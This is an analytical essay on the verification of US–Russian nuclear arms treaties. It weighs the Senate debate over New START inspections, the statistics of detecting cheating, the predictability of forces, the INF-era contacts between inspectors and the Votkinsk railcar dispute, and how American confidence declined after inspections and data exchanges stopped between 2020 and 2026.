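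Paula DeSutter, the State Department's assistant secretary for verification until 2009, made a more basic criticism in a Heritage Foundation talk, *Verification and the New START Treaty* (DeSutter 2010). She asked her audience to imagine that inspectors found six warheads on a missile they had thought carried a couple. "So what?" she said, because the discovery would reveal nothing about any other missile.

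Senator Kit Bond, the senior Republican on the Intelligence Committee, also complained in an 18 November speech, printed as *New START Treaty*, that ten inspections a year would sample only 2 to 3 percent of the Russian force. He argued that even if an inspection exposed a false declaration, it would not prove that Russia had exceeded the limit of 1,550 warheads, and Russia could always find an excuse.

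In the Federation of American Scientists' *Responding to Senator Bond on New START*, Oelrich answered the complaint about percentages by arguing that the number of checks matters far more than the fraction of the force inspected. If a tenth of the missiles carry false loads, ten checks will catch at least one about 67 percent of the time in a force of 100 and about 65 percent of the time in a force of 10,000.

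Bond was wrong about the statistics, but Oelrich's answer holds only if the cheater falsifies the loads on the same share of its missiles whatever the size of its force. Thirty false loads make up 10 percent of a force of 300 but only 3 percent of a force of 1,000, where ten checks would have a 26 percent chance of catching at least one. Each hidden warhead does matter more as arsenals shrink, which is why critics argued that inspections must then become stricter, but inspectors are also more likely to find it in a smaller force.

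DeSutter also overstated her case. If one missile in 300 carries a false load, a random check has one chance in 300 of finding it. If 30 do, the chance of finding one is one in ten. A single discovery would be good reason to suspect other missiles, because it is 30 times as likely when cheating is that widespread.

She and Bond were right, however, that a discovery might not lead to a confident accusation, as the Senate committee conceded. If a missile carried more warheads than Russia had declared for any missile of that type, the committee thought it would be reasonable to conclude that Russia was cheating. If Russia had declared different loads for missiles of the same type, one wrong number might be a clerical error. Several wrong numbers would suggest systematic cheating, but even that might be hard to prove.

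If Washington waited until inspectors found two false loads before accusing anyone, its chance of detecting a violation involving 30 falsely loaded missiles within a year would fall from 65 to 26 percent. For ten such missiles, the chance over five years would fall from 82 to 50 percent. With 30 false loads, inspectors would still make two discoveries within five years about 97 percent of the time. The delay matters less for a treaty that lasts ten years than for one that might collapse in a crisis.

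### Cheating that would matter

Supporters also replied that inspectors did not need to catch everything. In *New START Verification*, written for the Arms Control Association, Thielmann (2010) argued that verification needed to detect only militarily significant cheating. He thought START I guarded against highly improbable kinds of cheating because it was written in a time of deep suspicion. The Arms Control Association (2010) also answered DeSutter directly in July, calling her concerns unwarranted.

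No one in the dispute said exactly how many extra warheads would be significant. Oelrich dismissed a difference of a tenth, noting that the number of American warheads ready to launch changes by about that much whenever a missile submarine starts or ends a patrol. A tenth of the treaty limit is 155 warheads. At three extra warheads per missile, a cheater would need to falsify the warhead counts of 52 missiles, and ten random checks a year in a force of 300 would catch at least one of them about 85 percent of the time. By this standard, ten inspections a year would probably have exposed a violation barely large enough to matter.

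Robert Gates, then secretary of defense, went further, telling the committee that extra Russian warheads would have little or no effect on America's ability to retaliate, because submarines at sea and bombers on alert would survive however many Russia had. He wrote that Russia could not cheat in a militarily significant way, partly because of the inspections and other verification measures and partly because of how the United States would arrange its own forces.

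Bond asked what the treaty was worth if no amount of Russian cheating would matter militarily. He thought that a large build-up would greatly increase tension even if the submarines survived it. He also said Russia could prepare for one legally by deploying a missile with one warhead, testing the same type with six, and storing the other five nearby. Inspectors would find no violation. Oelrich replied that the United States had far more empty places on its missiles than Russia did, so Russia would lose a race to add warheads.

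Gates makes a good case that the United States was secure under the treaty, but his argument makes deterrence a weaker reason for having inspectors. If the submarines make large violations pointless, Russia had little reason to attempt them even without inspectors. Ten years later, critics such as Smith (2020), in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, still thought that the negotiators had made the treaty hard to verify by giving up START I's limits on what missiles could carry in return for flexibility.

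### Did Russia have a motive?

In the 2010 dispute over New START, both sides thought Russia had little reason to cheat. DeSutter predicted very few violations because the treaty forbade so little. The Senate committee, which supported the treaty, argued that Russia's forces would probably shrink for lack of money with or without a treaty, and that Moscow wanted to keep the United States from maintaining a much larger force. It added that if Russia did want the ability to add warheads quickly, it could build the missiles openly. The committee also pointed to the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which had no verification rules of its own partly because both governments had already decided on the cuts and neither was expected to want to cheat.

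If this is right, inspectors may deserve little credit for Russian compliance. The argument applies better to missiles than to warheads, though. Russia was already below the treaty's limits on missiles and launchers, but Oelrich pointed out that it would have to cut its warheads significantly. Satellites could not check the warhead limit, so Russia's motive to cheat was strongest where Washington most needed inspectors, even if it was not very strong.

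In July 2010, the State Department found that Russia had kept to START I's central limits for all 15 years of the treaty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Russia broke several lesser rules in the same period. It kept American inspectors from measuring the canisters of some rail-mobile missiles, and it used warhead covers that Washington considered too large. The commission that handled such disputes issued 55 agreements and 40 joint statements. The Senate committee thought that Russia usually broke the rules to save money, not to keep extra weapons.

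Some of these violations happened in front of the inspectors. The penalty was a complaint in a commission, and the savings or the secrecy must have seemed worth it. Russia behaved differently on the central limits, where exposure could have ended the treaty. Deterrence would produce this pattern, but so would a lack of interest in extra missiles while the Russian economy was collapsing.

Lippitz and Strait noted that a country might cheat on a small scale as a hedge, in case the other side abandoned the treaty. Inspections reduced the need for this hedge by giving each government some assurance that the other was complying. Russia's lack of motive to cheat may therefore have been partly a result of the inspections.

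### Detection without a response

DeSutter also raised an objection that she credited to the strategist Fred Iklé, who had asked, "After Detection—What?" A violator that expects no punishment has no reason to fear discovery. The Livermore model leads to the same conclusion. If the other side's response does a cheater no harm, then *p* equals 1 and cheating always scores 1, which is more than compliance scores however good the inspectors are.

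Treaties between the world wars limited the tonnage of warships without any reliable way to check it, and Germany and Japan built ships well over their allowance. Thielmann argued in the February 2010 version of his paper that the lack of verification had encouraged such violations and inhibited responses to them. But he also blamed the other parties' lack of resolve. One of his examples, the Treaty of Versailles, weakens his argument because, as Graybeal and Krepon had pointed out, inspectors could not make Germany comply with it. Better measurements of German battleships would not have helped much if nobody was prepared to act on them.

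The Senate committee acknowledged that the United States could do little about the Soviet biological weapons programme except publish the evidence and prepare for an attack. The publicity hurt Soviet prestige, and Moscow eventually dismantled Biopreparat's weapons work or turned it to acceptable purposes. It also dismantled the Krasnoyarsk radar after six years of American pressure. Responses without force can work, but these were slow, and the prospect of them had not deterred either violation.

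Under New START, Washington could respond to cheating more quickly by putting stored warheads back on its missiles, many of which it planned to deploy with fewer warheads than they could carry. Gates wrote that this ability would help deter any future Russian leader from cheating, and Russian comments during the negotiations suggested that Moscow took it seriously. Inspectors could supply the evidence to justify such a response. Lippitz and Strait thought that a confirmed finding would make it much easier for a government to find the political will to respond. The same reasoning poses a problem for supporters of the military significance argument, because officials would find it hard to punish a violation they had already called harmless.

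### Why compliance does not prove deterrence

A government that appears to comply may have feared the inspectors, may never have wanted to cheat, or may be cheating successfully. The record looks the same in all three cases, and as the Bayesian example showed, a clean inspection can only make the third less likely. The Senate committee admitted that Americans rarely judge verification by its effect on the other side's calculations, because they cannot be certain what its leaders are thinking.

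Comparing treaties does not show whether inspections deterred cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale, whereas START I had hundreds of inspections and Russia kept its main limits. But the weapons and the governments' motives differed, and governments tend to write strict inspections into the treaties they care most about enforcing. To isolate the effect of inspections, one would need two similar treaties, one with inspections and one without, whose parties were equally tempted to cheat.

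Better evidence could come from inside the governments concerned. Vitaly Katayev's note on the Krasnoyarsk radar shows that archives can reveal what officials knew about a violation. To show deterrence, a similar document would have to record that officials considered hiding missiles or loading them with too many warheads, and decided against it because of the inspectors. The senators and analysts of 2010 based their arguments on incentives instead. On that evidence, inspections probably made large-scale cheating on warheads not worth the risk for Russia, but it is much less clear that Russia was ever tempted to cheat.

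## Predictability and contacts between militaries

Missiles and submarines take so long to produce that a government deciding what to build must estimate its rival's forces well before those forces exist. Predictability means that the range of plausible estimates is narrow. It differs from confidence in compliance, because a government can be sure that its rival is obeying a treaty today and still have little idea what the rival will do later.

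### How a wider range leads to larger forces

Suppose American planners want as many deployed warheads as Russia will have in five years, and their best estimate is 1,550. With good information, they think every number from 1,400 to 1,700 is equally likely. With poor information, the range is 1,050 to 2,050. If they minded a surplus warhead as much as a missing one, they would build 1,550 in both cases. But planners usually fear a shortage more. If they consider a missing warhead nine times as bad as a surplus one, they should keep building until the chance of needing another falls to one in ten. They reach that point at 1,670 warheads with good information and at 1,950 with poor information, so the added uncertainty leads them to build 280 more.

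Russian planners would then want to match 1,950 American warheads. If they were equally uncertain and cautious, they would aim for 2,350, and the Americans would answer with 2,750. Each step adds 400 warheads, compared with 120 when the range is narrow.

General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces in 2010, warned of this problem while the Senate was considering New START. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, quoted him in a speech on 15 December, printed as *New START Treaty*. Chilton predicted that without the treaty the United States would quickly lose insight into Russian forces. He said that modernising American forces and hedging against a wrong estimate would become more complicated and more expensive, and that planners would have to use "worst-case analyses regarding our own force requirements".

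Feinstein added two drawbacks of going without a treaty that Chilton had not mentioned. The Washington Times had reported that intelligence agencies would need to point more satellites at Russia, although the military could use those satellites over Iraq and Afghanistan. Vladimir Putin had said that if the Senate rejected the treaty, Russia would have to respond, including by enlarging its stockpile. Putin may only have been putting pressure on the senators, but this is the reaction we would expect from the example.

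Hedging is not always expensive, however. In *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (2026), Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official who opposed New START, cites a 2020 Congressional Budget Office estimate that the United States could raise its deployed force to 3,500 warheads for only $100 million, and notes that the spending would be spread over several years. Uploading stored warheads is cheap because the missiles already exist. New submarines, bombers and missiles cost far more, and a planner who expects the worst for long enough will want those too.

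In February 2026, two days before New START expired, Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the treaty, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "stable deterrence is driven by predictability". In her written testimony, she argued that uncertainty about a rival's nuclear forces may lead Washington to spend more on its own than it needs to, at the expense of conventional forces. Neither she nor Chilton, as Feinstein quoted him, estimated how much more, so they explained why predictability should save money but did not show that it did.

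### Limits, notifications or inspections?

A rival's future force is its present force plus whatever it adds, minus whatever it retires. Declarations and inspections mainly reveal the present force, notifications report changes as they happen, and limits restrict how large the changes may be. Inspecting a Russian missile could not reveal what Moscow would decide five years later.

How much inspectors can narrow a forecast therefore depends on whether limits are in force. Suppose that without inspectors, American estimates of the present Russian force could be off by 300 warheads. Suppose also that, with limits in force, forecasts of the next five years' changes could be off by 100. If the two errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

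√(300² + 100²) ≈ 316

When forces are limited, inspectors who removed all doubt about the present force would cut the error in a forecast of the future force from 316 to 100, or by about two-thirds. If there were no limits and forecasts of the changes could be off by 800, the combined error would be about 854, and the same inspectors would cut it only to 800, or by about 6 percent.

New START's limits did not force Russia to cut its deployed forces. Schneider notes that Russia was already below the limits on deployed warheads and on deployed missiles and bombers when the treaty took effect in February 2011, and Feinstein had told the Senate that Russian forces had been shrinking for a decade. An analyst who extended that trend might have made a good forecast. The limits mattered more for the upper end of the forecast, because planners could rule out a sudden reversal of the trend as long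 as Moscow respected them.

Gottemoeller's position in 2026 suggests that she also gave the limits much of the credit for predictability. She wrote that "some essential predictability" had survived since Putin suspended the treaty in February 2023, because Russia had stayed within the limits and the United States could confirm Russian deployments by satellite and other remote means. She wanted to keep the limits for another year, as Putin had proposed, even though his offer did not restore inspections. She mainly feared that Russia would rapidly add warheads to its missiles. In 2023, a congressional commission on which she had served found that Russia's new missiles had substantial room for extra warheads and that its warhead factories had spare capacity.

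Gottemoeller also valued the notifications, of which the two countries had exchanged 25,000. At the hearing, she said a notice could explain an apparent excess of deployed warheads, for instance if Russia had withdrawn a missile submarine from deployment. Without the notice, American analysts might count the submarine's warheads and suspect a violation. The two countries sent notifications as changes occurred, whereas inspectors visited at most 18 times a year. But a false notification was riskier for Russia when an inspector might compare the missiles at a base with the database.

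The number of warheads on each missile was the fact that depended most on inspectors, but it is a poor guide to the future. Building a submarine takes years, so a satellite photograph of a shipyard gives long warning. A crew can add warheads to a missile much faster, so a correct count this year does not rule out a larger load next year. Repeated counts might have given early warning of an increase, but they could not have shown planners whether Moscow intended one.

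The treaty's limits probably did most to make Russian forces predictable, as General Hyten thought. Declarations and notifications supplied the detail. Inspectors contributed indirectly, by giving Washington better reason to believe that Russia was keeping the limits and reporting accurately. Their contribution would have been largest if Washington had distrusted Russia's figures but expected Russia to keep the limits, an unusual combination.

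### The critics of 2026

Admiral Charles Richard, who led Strategic Command some years after Chilton, testified alongside Gottemoeller and valued inspections even less. He agreed that verification reduces the "error bars" around intelligence estimates, but called this benefit "very minor" compared with the weapons that Russia and China could build without any limit.

Timothy Morrison, who had worked on the first Trump administration's national security staff, quoted former Secretary of State Mike Pompeo as saying that New START limited only 45 percent of Russia's nuclear arsenal but 92 percent of America's. The difference came from Russia's large stock of short-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not cover. Morrison thought the treaty's monitoring rules would not be adequate for those weapons either. Richard also pointed to the new long-range systems that Russia had developed outside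 the treaty, some of them nuclear-propelled.

If Morrison's figure is right, even perfect knowledge of the weapons New START limited left more than half of the Russian arsenal uncertain. Gottemoeller replied that faulting the treaty for not limiting short-range weapons was "a bit bizarre", since it was never meant to do so. She accepted that the next treaty should cover all warheads, and in her written testimony she agreed that future negotiators must deal with Russia's new systems, most of which appeared after New START took effect. Her reply is a good defence of the negotiators, but it does not answer the critics' point that a treaty can make one part of an arsenal predictable while the owner expands another.

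The critics also thought that one country's predictability mattered less when there were two rivals. Schneider notes that in 2018 American officials estimated that China had about 200 warheads and did not expect a major expansion. By 2022 the Pentagon was forecasting about 1,500 by 2035. Richard told the committee that he had always advised his staff to double or triple the Chinese numbers that intelligence agencies predicted, and to divide the predicted time by two or three. He said the rule had held up in the four years since he retired. Nobody at the hearing applied it to the Pentagon's forecast, but it would give 3,000 to 4,500 Chinese warheads within about five years.

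Richard meant this as a criticism of the intelligence agencies, but it also supports Chilton's view. China had accepted no limits, declarations or inspections, and an experienced commander had concluded that he should plan for two or three times the official number. The comparison does not show how much the lack of inspections alone mattered, because limits and declarations were missing too. China was also expanding quickly, so high estimates may have been correct.

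Schneider's argument about Russia shows how a gap in information can push estimates upward. He writes that because American inspectors had not visited since March 2020, Russia "could already have covertly uploaded" much of its force, and he later calls it likely that Russia has uploaded at least some of it. As evidence, he cites Russia's record of breaking other treaties and doubts about whether inspectors could ever have verified the warhead limit. He also thinks Russia's strategic force might be as much as 2,000 warheads larger than the Federation of American Scientists estimates. On that basis, he wants the United States to upload its own missiles.

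Schneider is doing the worst-case planning that Chilton predicted, though he would presumably call it prudence. China's growth gives him a separate reason for wanting more warheads. Inspections at the old rate might not have changed his mind, since he thought the treaty was hard to verify even with them, but they would have given his opponents much better evidence against an estimate 2,000 warheads higher.

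Schneider is more persuasive when he criticises New START for relying so heavily on inspectors. Analysts could still use START I's counting rules and telemetry exchanges when no inspectors were visiting, but only inspectors could check the warhead numbers declared under New START. New START's negotiators got a more accurate warhead count, but they made the treaty's most important number harder to confirm if inspections stopped.

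### Military contacts before and after 1988

Supporters also valued the contacts that inspections created, both between inspectors and their escorts and among the technicians who lived near the other side's factories. The two militaries already had some experience of such contact. Until 1990, Britain and France kept liaison missions in East Germany like the American one that may have discovered the SS-23s, and the Soviet Union kept missions in the western zones. The missions officially existed to maintain relations between the occupying commanders, but the Western teams, often an officer, a sergeant and a driver in one car, also toured East Germany collecting intelligence.

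Lajoie had led the American mission before he ran the inspection agency, according to Harahan. Some of the agency's early experience therefore came from a unit that had combined liaison with spying. Another precedent was the Stockholm Document of 1986, an agreement among 35 countries that let small teams inspect large military exercises. Only five inspections took place under it in 1987, one of them American. The INF Treaty gave the American and Soviet governments the right to more than 340 inspections in its first year.

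INF inspections put officers from both countries to work on the same task. An American team had up to ten members at most sites. Lajoie usually staffed it with a lieutenant colonel in command, a civilian deputy who knew the Soviet Union, two military linguists, and specialists in the missiles they would see. Lajoie thought the team leader mattered more than any technical expert. Some members had served in the American missile units that the treaty was abolishing. The Soviet inspectors were mostly senior missile officers, and their chief, General Vladimir Medvedev, said their average age was a little over 40.

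At the end of each visit, the inspection team leader wrote a factual report listing the type of inspection, the site, and the numbers of missiles, launchers and support equipment. The leaders of both teams signed two copies, and each side kept one. Their governments then judged compliance. Because both leaders had signed the report, neither government could easily claim later that its own officers had counted something different.

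Participants mostly described these visits as friendly. Tamara Suwalow McKenna, an American Coast Guard linguist who took part in 34 inspections, had expected more formality and was surprised at how hard the Soviets worked to show they were complying. Her escorts told her she was doing a man's job. Some of them regretted destroying equipment they had maintained for years, but she never heard one call the treaty a mistake.

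The longest contacts were at the two missile plants, in Votkinsk and Magna, Utah. The first Soviet team at Magna delayed its work until 5 July 1988 so that the Americans could celebrate Independence Day. Its members spoke at local clubs and attended sports events, always with American escorts, but the Americans did not allow them to visit private homes. In June 1989, the Americans at Votkinsk held an open house for more than 200 people to mark the completion of their living quarters.

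These relations had limits. Phyllis Sanders, an American nurse who began work at Votkinsk in 1991, described about 30 people living on roughly two and a half acres. They had to ask a day ahead to leave, the Russians often refused, and an escort always went with them. Still, she studied the Russian medical system closely, ate with officials in the countryside, and attended an Easter service. Up to 23 of the 30 Americans there were employees of a contractor, the Hughes Technical Services Company, rather than soldiers. The officers in charge changed often, but some kept coming back. According to Harahan, Colonel Anatoly Samarin had led the Soviet team at Magna four times by May 1991.

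### The railcar at Votkinsk

The best-documented test of these relations came in early 1990, when a dispute over procedure turned into an accusation that Moscow had broken the treaty. By then the Americans had installed the X-ray machine meant to rule out hidden SS-20s at Votkinsk. In late February, Soviet officials objected to the machine's operating rules, its radiation safety, and the arrangements for storing its magnetic tapes. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered each objection by citing the treaty and an agreement the two governments had signed in December, but the Soviets did not accept his answers.

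On 1 March, a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and Peterson asked to X-ray it. The Soviets refused because they had not yet agreed that the machine was ready for use. The two sides moved the railcar into a building in the American compound, where inspectors watched it while their governments discussed what to do.

The railcar stayed there until the evening of 9 March, when plant officials announced that it would leave immediately. Peterson declared that the officials had denied the United States its treaty rights, and had the railcar photographed. He also asked the Soviets to open the missile's canister, which they did. Two more railcars left the same day after a manual inspection but without an X-ray, despite American objections.

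Secretary of State James Baker protested to Foreign Minister Shevardnadze, and the governments sent experts to the plant. George Look, a Pentagon official, led the American group, and Lev Kokurin of the Soviet defence industry led the Soviet one. They spent five days at Votkinsk with Peterson, Colonel George Connell and the Soviet official Anatoly Tomilov. Connell spoke fluent Russian and had helped run the American site in its first year. The two groups agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the machine could detect. Harahan records that the Americans were X-raying railcars under the new procedures by the end of March.

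Peterson's discussions with his Soviet counterparts at the plant failed, and it took a protest from Baker to bring in negotiators with more authority. The contacts were still useful. For eight days, both sides accepted a temporary arrangement that kept the disputed missile in view. The Soviets refused the X-ray but opened the canister, which gave Washington some evidence that they were not hiding an SS-20. The experts could examine the machine together, and several of them had dealt with Votkinsk for almost two years.

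However, the inspections themselves had caused the dispute over tapes and radiation, although Washington would have known less about what was leaving the plant without Americans at the gate. Even after the settlement, the American arms control agency covered the incident in its February 1991 report to Congress on Soviet noncompliance.

### Weighing the testimony

Almost everything known about the benefits of these contacts comes from people who took part in them. Harahan was the inspection agency's historian, and Lajoie had commissioned his book. Inspectors who believed in their work had reason to remember friendly escorts and good meals. The agency had also chosen many of its team leaders for their knowledge of Russian language and culture, so they may have got on with Soviet officers better than others would have.

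The late 1980s were also an unusually favourable time for friendly contacts. Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy before the first inspector landed, and relations were improving in many other ways, so inspectors and escorts probably benefited from the improvement more than they caused it. In his talk, given about a year after inspections began, Lajoie expected more contact and mutual understanding and "hopefully more predictability" in the relationship, but thought it too early for euphoric predictions. He also called satellites and other national technical means (NTM) "by far the more crucial capability" for verifying the treaty.

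Some useful contacts do not require inspectors. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in September 1987, exchanged notices of missile launches and then carried the INF Treaty's notifications around the clock. In 2026 Gottemoeller suggested similar launch notices and better emergency communications as a way to begin talks with China. Richard, who opposed extending New START's limits, agreed that it was worth talking to China about how to operate nuclear weapons responsibly. He thought Americans and Russians had learned this over the course of the Cold War, but was not sure China had.

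Governments can also use face-to-face meetings to deliver warnings. In her written testimony, Gottemoeller argued that demanding an explanation in person shows the other side that it cannot hide misconduct, and that this has its own deterrent value. She was writing mainly about diplomats using their rights under a treaty. Inspectors seldom had the authority to give such warnings, but their reports could give diplomats something specific to ask about.

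More than thirty years of contact between officers did not prevent Russia from refusing inspections in 2022 or suspending New START in 2023, and the contacts did not survive the break. This is strong evidence that friendly relations between officers cannot hold a treaty together when leaders no longer want it. It is weaker evidence against the claim that contacts reduce misunderstandings, because Moscow did not suspend the treaty over a misunderstanding. Officers had also already stopped visiting each other's bases in 2020, during the pandemic.

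## What was lost when inspections stopped

New START ended in stages, so its last six years come closest to an experiment on the value of each source of information. Inspections stopped in March 2020, and Russia stopped sending declarations and notifications in February 2023. The treaty's limits expired in February 2026, along with the promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites. In the earlier gap between START I and New START, inspections and data had stopped at the same time.

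### Fourteen months on satellites alone

The last American inspectors had to leave Russia by midnight on 4 December 2009. Almost a year later, Gottemoeller (2010), in *Let's Get Back to Work with Russia*, wrote that the United States had received no data on Russian strategic forces since then and was relying only on national technical means, for the first time since the late 1980s. She predicted that American understanding of Russian missiles and bombers would "diminish over time", but she did not name anything that officials had already lost track of. As a senior State Department official urging senators to approve New START, she had good reason to give an example if she could do so publicly.

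When the data resumed in 2011, they showed Russia already below the new limits on deployed warheads and on deployed missiles and bombers. As far as is publicly known, nothing in the figures shocked American analysts. But the gap had lasted only 14 months, a short time compared with how long it takes to build a missile force, and it followed 15 years of START I inspections. The gap also could not show whether knowledge of warhead loads had decayed, because START I counted warheads by type of missile. Washington therefore had no full set of actual loads from 2009 to compare with the Russian figures of 2011.

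### Declarations that nobody could check

In March 2020 the two governments agreed to halt inspections because of the pandemic. By then they had carried out 328 under New START, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) in the American Journal of International Law. That was nearly every inspection the treaty had allowed.

Declarations continued after inspections stopped. Defense Daily's *Russia Added 100-Plus Warheads Under New START in Last Year* reported that Russia's declaration in early 2021 listed over 100 more deployed warheads than a year before. Without inspectors, American analysts could follow the increase only if the Russian figures were true.

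For almost two years after inspections stopped, Washington was willing to assume that Russia was complying with New START. The State Department still certified Russia's compliance in early 2022. *Trust Without Verification* (Schneider, 2022) quoted that certification as an example of what was wrong with American arms control.

The United States ended the joint pause in June 2022 and announced on 8 August that it would send an inspection team. Russia immediately exempted all its facilities from inspection, using a clause that the United States said applied only to specific problems at specific sites. Russia argued that American visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from flying to the United States. In November, Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's commission where the two sides were to discuss the dispute.

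In January 2023 the State Department told Congress that it could no longer certify Russian compliance. It found Russia in breach for refusing the inspections and the meeting, but was more cautious about warhead numbers. Russia's latest declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the treaty limit. According to the Arms Control Association, officials thought Russia was probably under the limit at the end of the year but could not determine whether it had stayed under it all year. The Washington Times (2023) reported their two reasons, Russia's closeness to the limit and "our inability to spot-check the accuracy of Russian warhead declarations".

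Inspectors had also been absent in 2021, when the State Department was willing to certify compliance. One difference was how close Russia's declared warhead count was to the limit. In March 2022 Russia declared 1,474 warheads, according to UPI (2023), so it would have had to omit at least 77 to be over the limit. In September, omitting two would have been enough. Russia's figures may have been as accurate as before, but the same doubt about them now mattered for certifying compliance.

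Newly deployed missiles could explain the rise in Russia's warhead count from 1,474 to 1,549, even if crews added no warheads to missiles already in service. Over the same six months, Russia's deployed missiles and bombers rose from 526 to 540. If the 14 additions carried five or six warheads each, as submarine missiles might, they would account for the whole increase. Inspectors could have helped test this explanation by counting warheads at a submarine base.

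The State Department also said that without inspections it had "less confidence in the accuracy of Russia's declarations", as the Federation of American Scientists noted. It added that if Russia had exceeded the limit earlier in 2022, the excess was not militarily significant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. So after nearly three years without inspectors, officials were unsure whether Russia had exceeded the legal limit by a few warheads, but they were not worried about the military balance.

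### When the data stopped too

Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending New START. A week later Russia stopped sending the declarations and notifications the treaty required, though it promised to respect the limits and to keep giving notice of missile launches.

The United States responded in kind. It withheld its half-yearly data from March, and in June it stopped sending most notifications and revoked the visas of Russia's inspectors, according to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2024). It still announced missile launches and major bomber exercises under separate agreements from 1988 and 1989, and that May it published its totals, including 1,419 deployed warheads.

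At first, U.S. officials could still judge that Russia had not done anything significant above the limits as of 1 July 2023, but they warned that their confidence would "diminish over time", according to Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*. Gottemoeller had used the same phrase in 2010. In 2024 the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, German and Russian experts, made the same prediction about the warhead limit.

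The State Department's annual findings followed this course:

| Year covered | What Russia provided | Finding on the warhead limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Declarations and notifications | Russia complied |
| 2022 | Declarations and notifications | No determination for the whole year, but Russia was probably under the limit at its end |
| 2023 | Little after February except launch notices | Russia "likely did not exceed" the limit |
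| 2024 | Little except launch notices | Russia did nothing large-scale above the limit, but may have exceeded it slightly for part of the year |

The finding for 2023, quoted by the Arms Control Association, was no more alarming than the one for 2022, though Washington had much less information. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks* reported that the department again complained that the missing inspections and data hurt its ability to verify the limit. If each lost source had made officials noticeably less certain, the finding for 2023, the first year without data, should have been worse than the one for 2022.

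The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* for 2024 gave the fullest account of what was missing. Officials had "high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale. They thought it had been close to the limit of 1,550 warheads for much of the year and might have gone over by a small number at times. They could not certify that Russia was complying with the treaty or determine that it had stayed within the warhead limit, though they did not think its conduct threatened American security. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it would keep to the limits, but refused to discuss these doubts.

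The department said it had lost Russia's twice-yearly declarations of its total deployed warheads, which included separate totals for land-based and submarine missiles and a figure for each missile and submarine base. With the end of inspections, Washington also lost ten warhead counts a year and the lists of individual missile loads that Russia gave inspectors at each base.

In 2010, senators disputed whether Russia could give inspectors true figures at each base while understating its national total. The department's account shows that, to do so, Russia would also have had to falsify the half-yearly figures for some bases. Inspectors visiting those bases could have added up the loads on their list and compared the sum with the declared figure, allowing for missiles that had moved since the declaration.

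Officials wrote that inspections, data and notifications supplied information that satellites and other national technical means "are not able to provide on their own". They conceded that resuming all three "would not have eliminated all uncertainty" about the exact number of Russian warheads in 2024, but said the measures would still have been "uniquely valuable" for judging whether Russia was within the limit.

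### One warhead per missile

Both statements can be true. Suppose, for example, that 50 of the 540 missiles and bombers in Russia's last declaration were bombers, which counted as one warhead each. The other 490 would then be missiles carrying 1,499 warheads, or about three each. If each missile had actually carried one more, the total would have been 2,039, nearly a third over the limit.

American analysts were unlikely to be wrong about every missile in the same direction. Suppose instead that they had to estimate each load from outside, and that each estimate was equally likely to be one too low, exactly right or one too high. If the errors were independent, most of them would cancel out. The typical error in the total would be

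√(490 × 2/3) ≈ 18 warheads

and 95 percent of the time the true total would be within about 35 of the estimate. An estimate of 1,549 would then mean a true total between about 1,514 and 1,584, with almost an even chance that Russia was over the limit. An estimate of 1,474 would put the true total between about 1,439 and 1,509, and Russia would almost certainly be complying. The analysts would be equally good at their job in both cases.

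Ten warhead counts a year would hardly reduce this kind of error. If inspectors removed all doubt about ten missiles, 480 would remain in doubt, and the typical error would fall from 18.1 to 17.9. Washington could not have determined from inspections alone whether a force so close to the limit was just above or just below it. Most of that information would have come from the declarations, which would have replaced the estimates with Russian figures that inspectors could then test.

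Inspectors are much more useful against an error that many missiles share. Suppose Russia had 150 missiles of one type, and analysts believed each carried three warheads when it carried four. Their estimate would be 150 too low, so even if they estimated a total of 1,474, the true total would be 1,624, which is over the limit. If Russia loaded all the missiles of that type alike, counting the warheads on one of them would reveal the mistake, much as a single measurement at Semipalatinsk revealed the error in American estimates of Soviet nuclear tests.

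The example is realistic. Grajewski, who studies nuclear policy at Sciences Po in Paris, writes in *Nuclear breakdown* that the Yars, Russia's main land-based missile, usually carried three or four warheads under New START but could carry up to six.

The total also changed as weapons went in and out of service. A Russian Borei submarine has 16 missiles, which Grajewski says carry six warheads each, or 96 in all. If one of these submarines entered long-term maintenance and its crew unloaded the missiles, a force with 1,549 warheads would drop to 1,453 until the submarine returned. Without a notification, analysts who saw the submarine in a shipyard would have to infer whether its missiles still counted as deployed. For a force this close to the limit, losing notifications may have harmed the warhead estimate as much as losing inspections.

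### Did national technical means suffice?

Gottemoeller told the Senate in February 2026 that the United States had used national technical means to confirm Russian deployments, including that they were within the limit of 1,550 warheads. About a year earlier, the State Department had said that it could not determine whether Russia was within that limit.

Her statement is easy to accept for missiles, launchers and bombers, which satellites could count before inspections began, but harder to accept for warheads. She was by then a lecturer at Stanford, and her testimony gave no evidence that would have settled the State Department's doubts. Her proposal to keep the limits for another year without inspections also made more sense if NTM could check them. In 2010, while arguing for a treaty with inspections, she had stressed how little Washington could learn from NTM alone. The two positions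 are compatible, because in 2026 she still described inspections and data exchange as additional tools, so her testimony does not support the view that inspections were unnecessary.

The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, published when the treaty expired, makes a better argument for remote intelligence. It points out that the United States relied on national technical means, not inspectors, when it judged that Russia might briefly have exceeded the warhead limit. Remote intelligence must have been quite precise if it could suggest an excess of a few warheads.

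The State Department's statement that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit could mean that analysts had detected a violation or only that they could not rule one out, since an estimate whose range includes the limit always leaves open a small violation. The department also based its doubts partly on how close Russia had been to the limit in its last declaration. That declaration was about two years old by 2024, but analysts could still start from it and from nine years of inspectors' reports on how Russia loaded its missiles. Nobody has shown what they could have learned about warheads from national technical means without those records.

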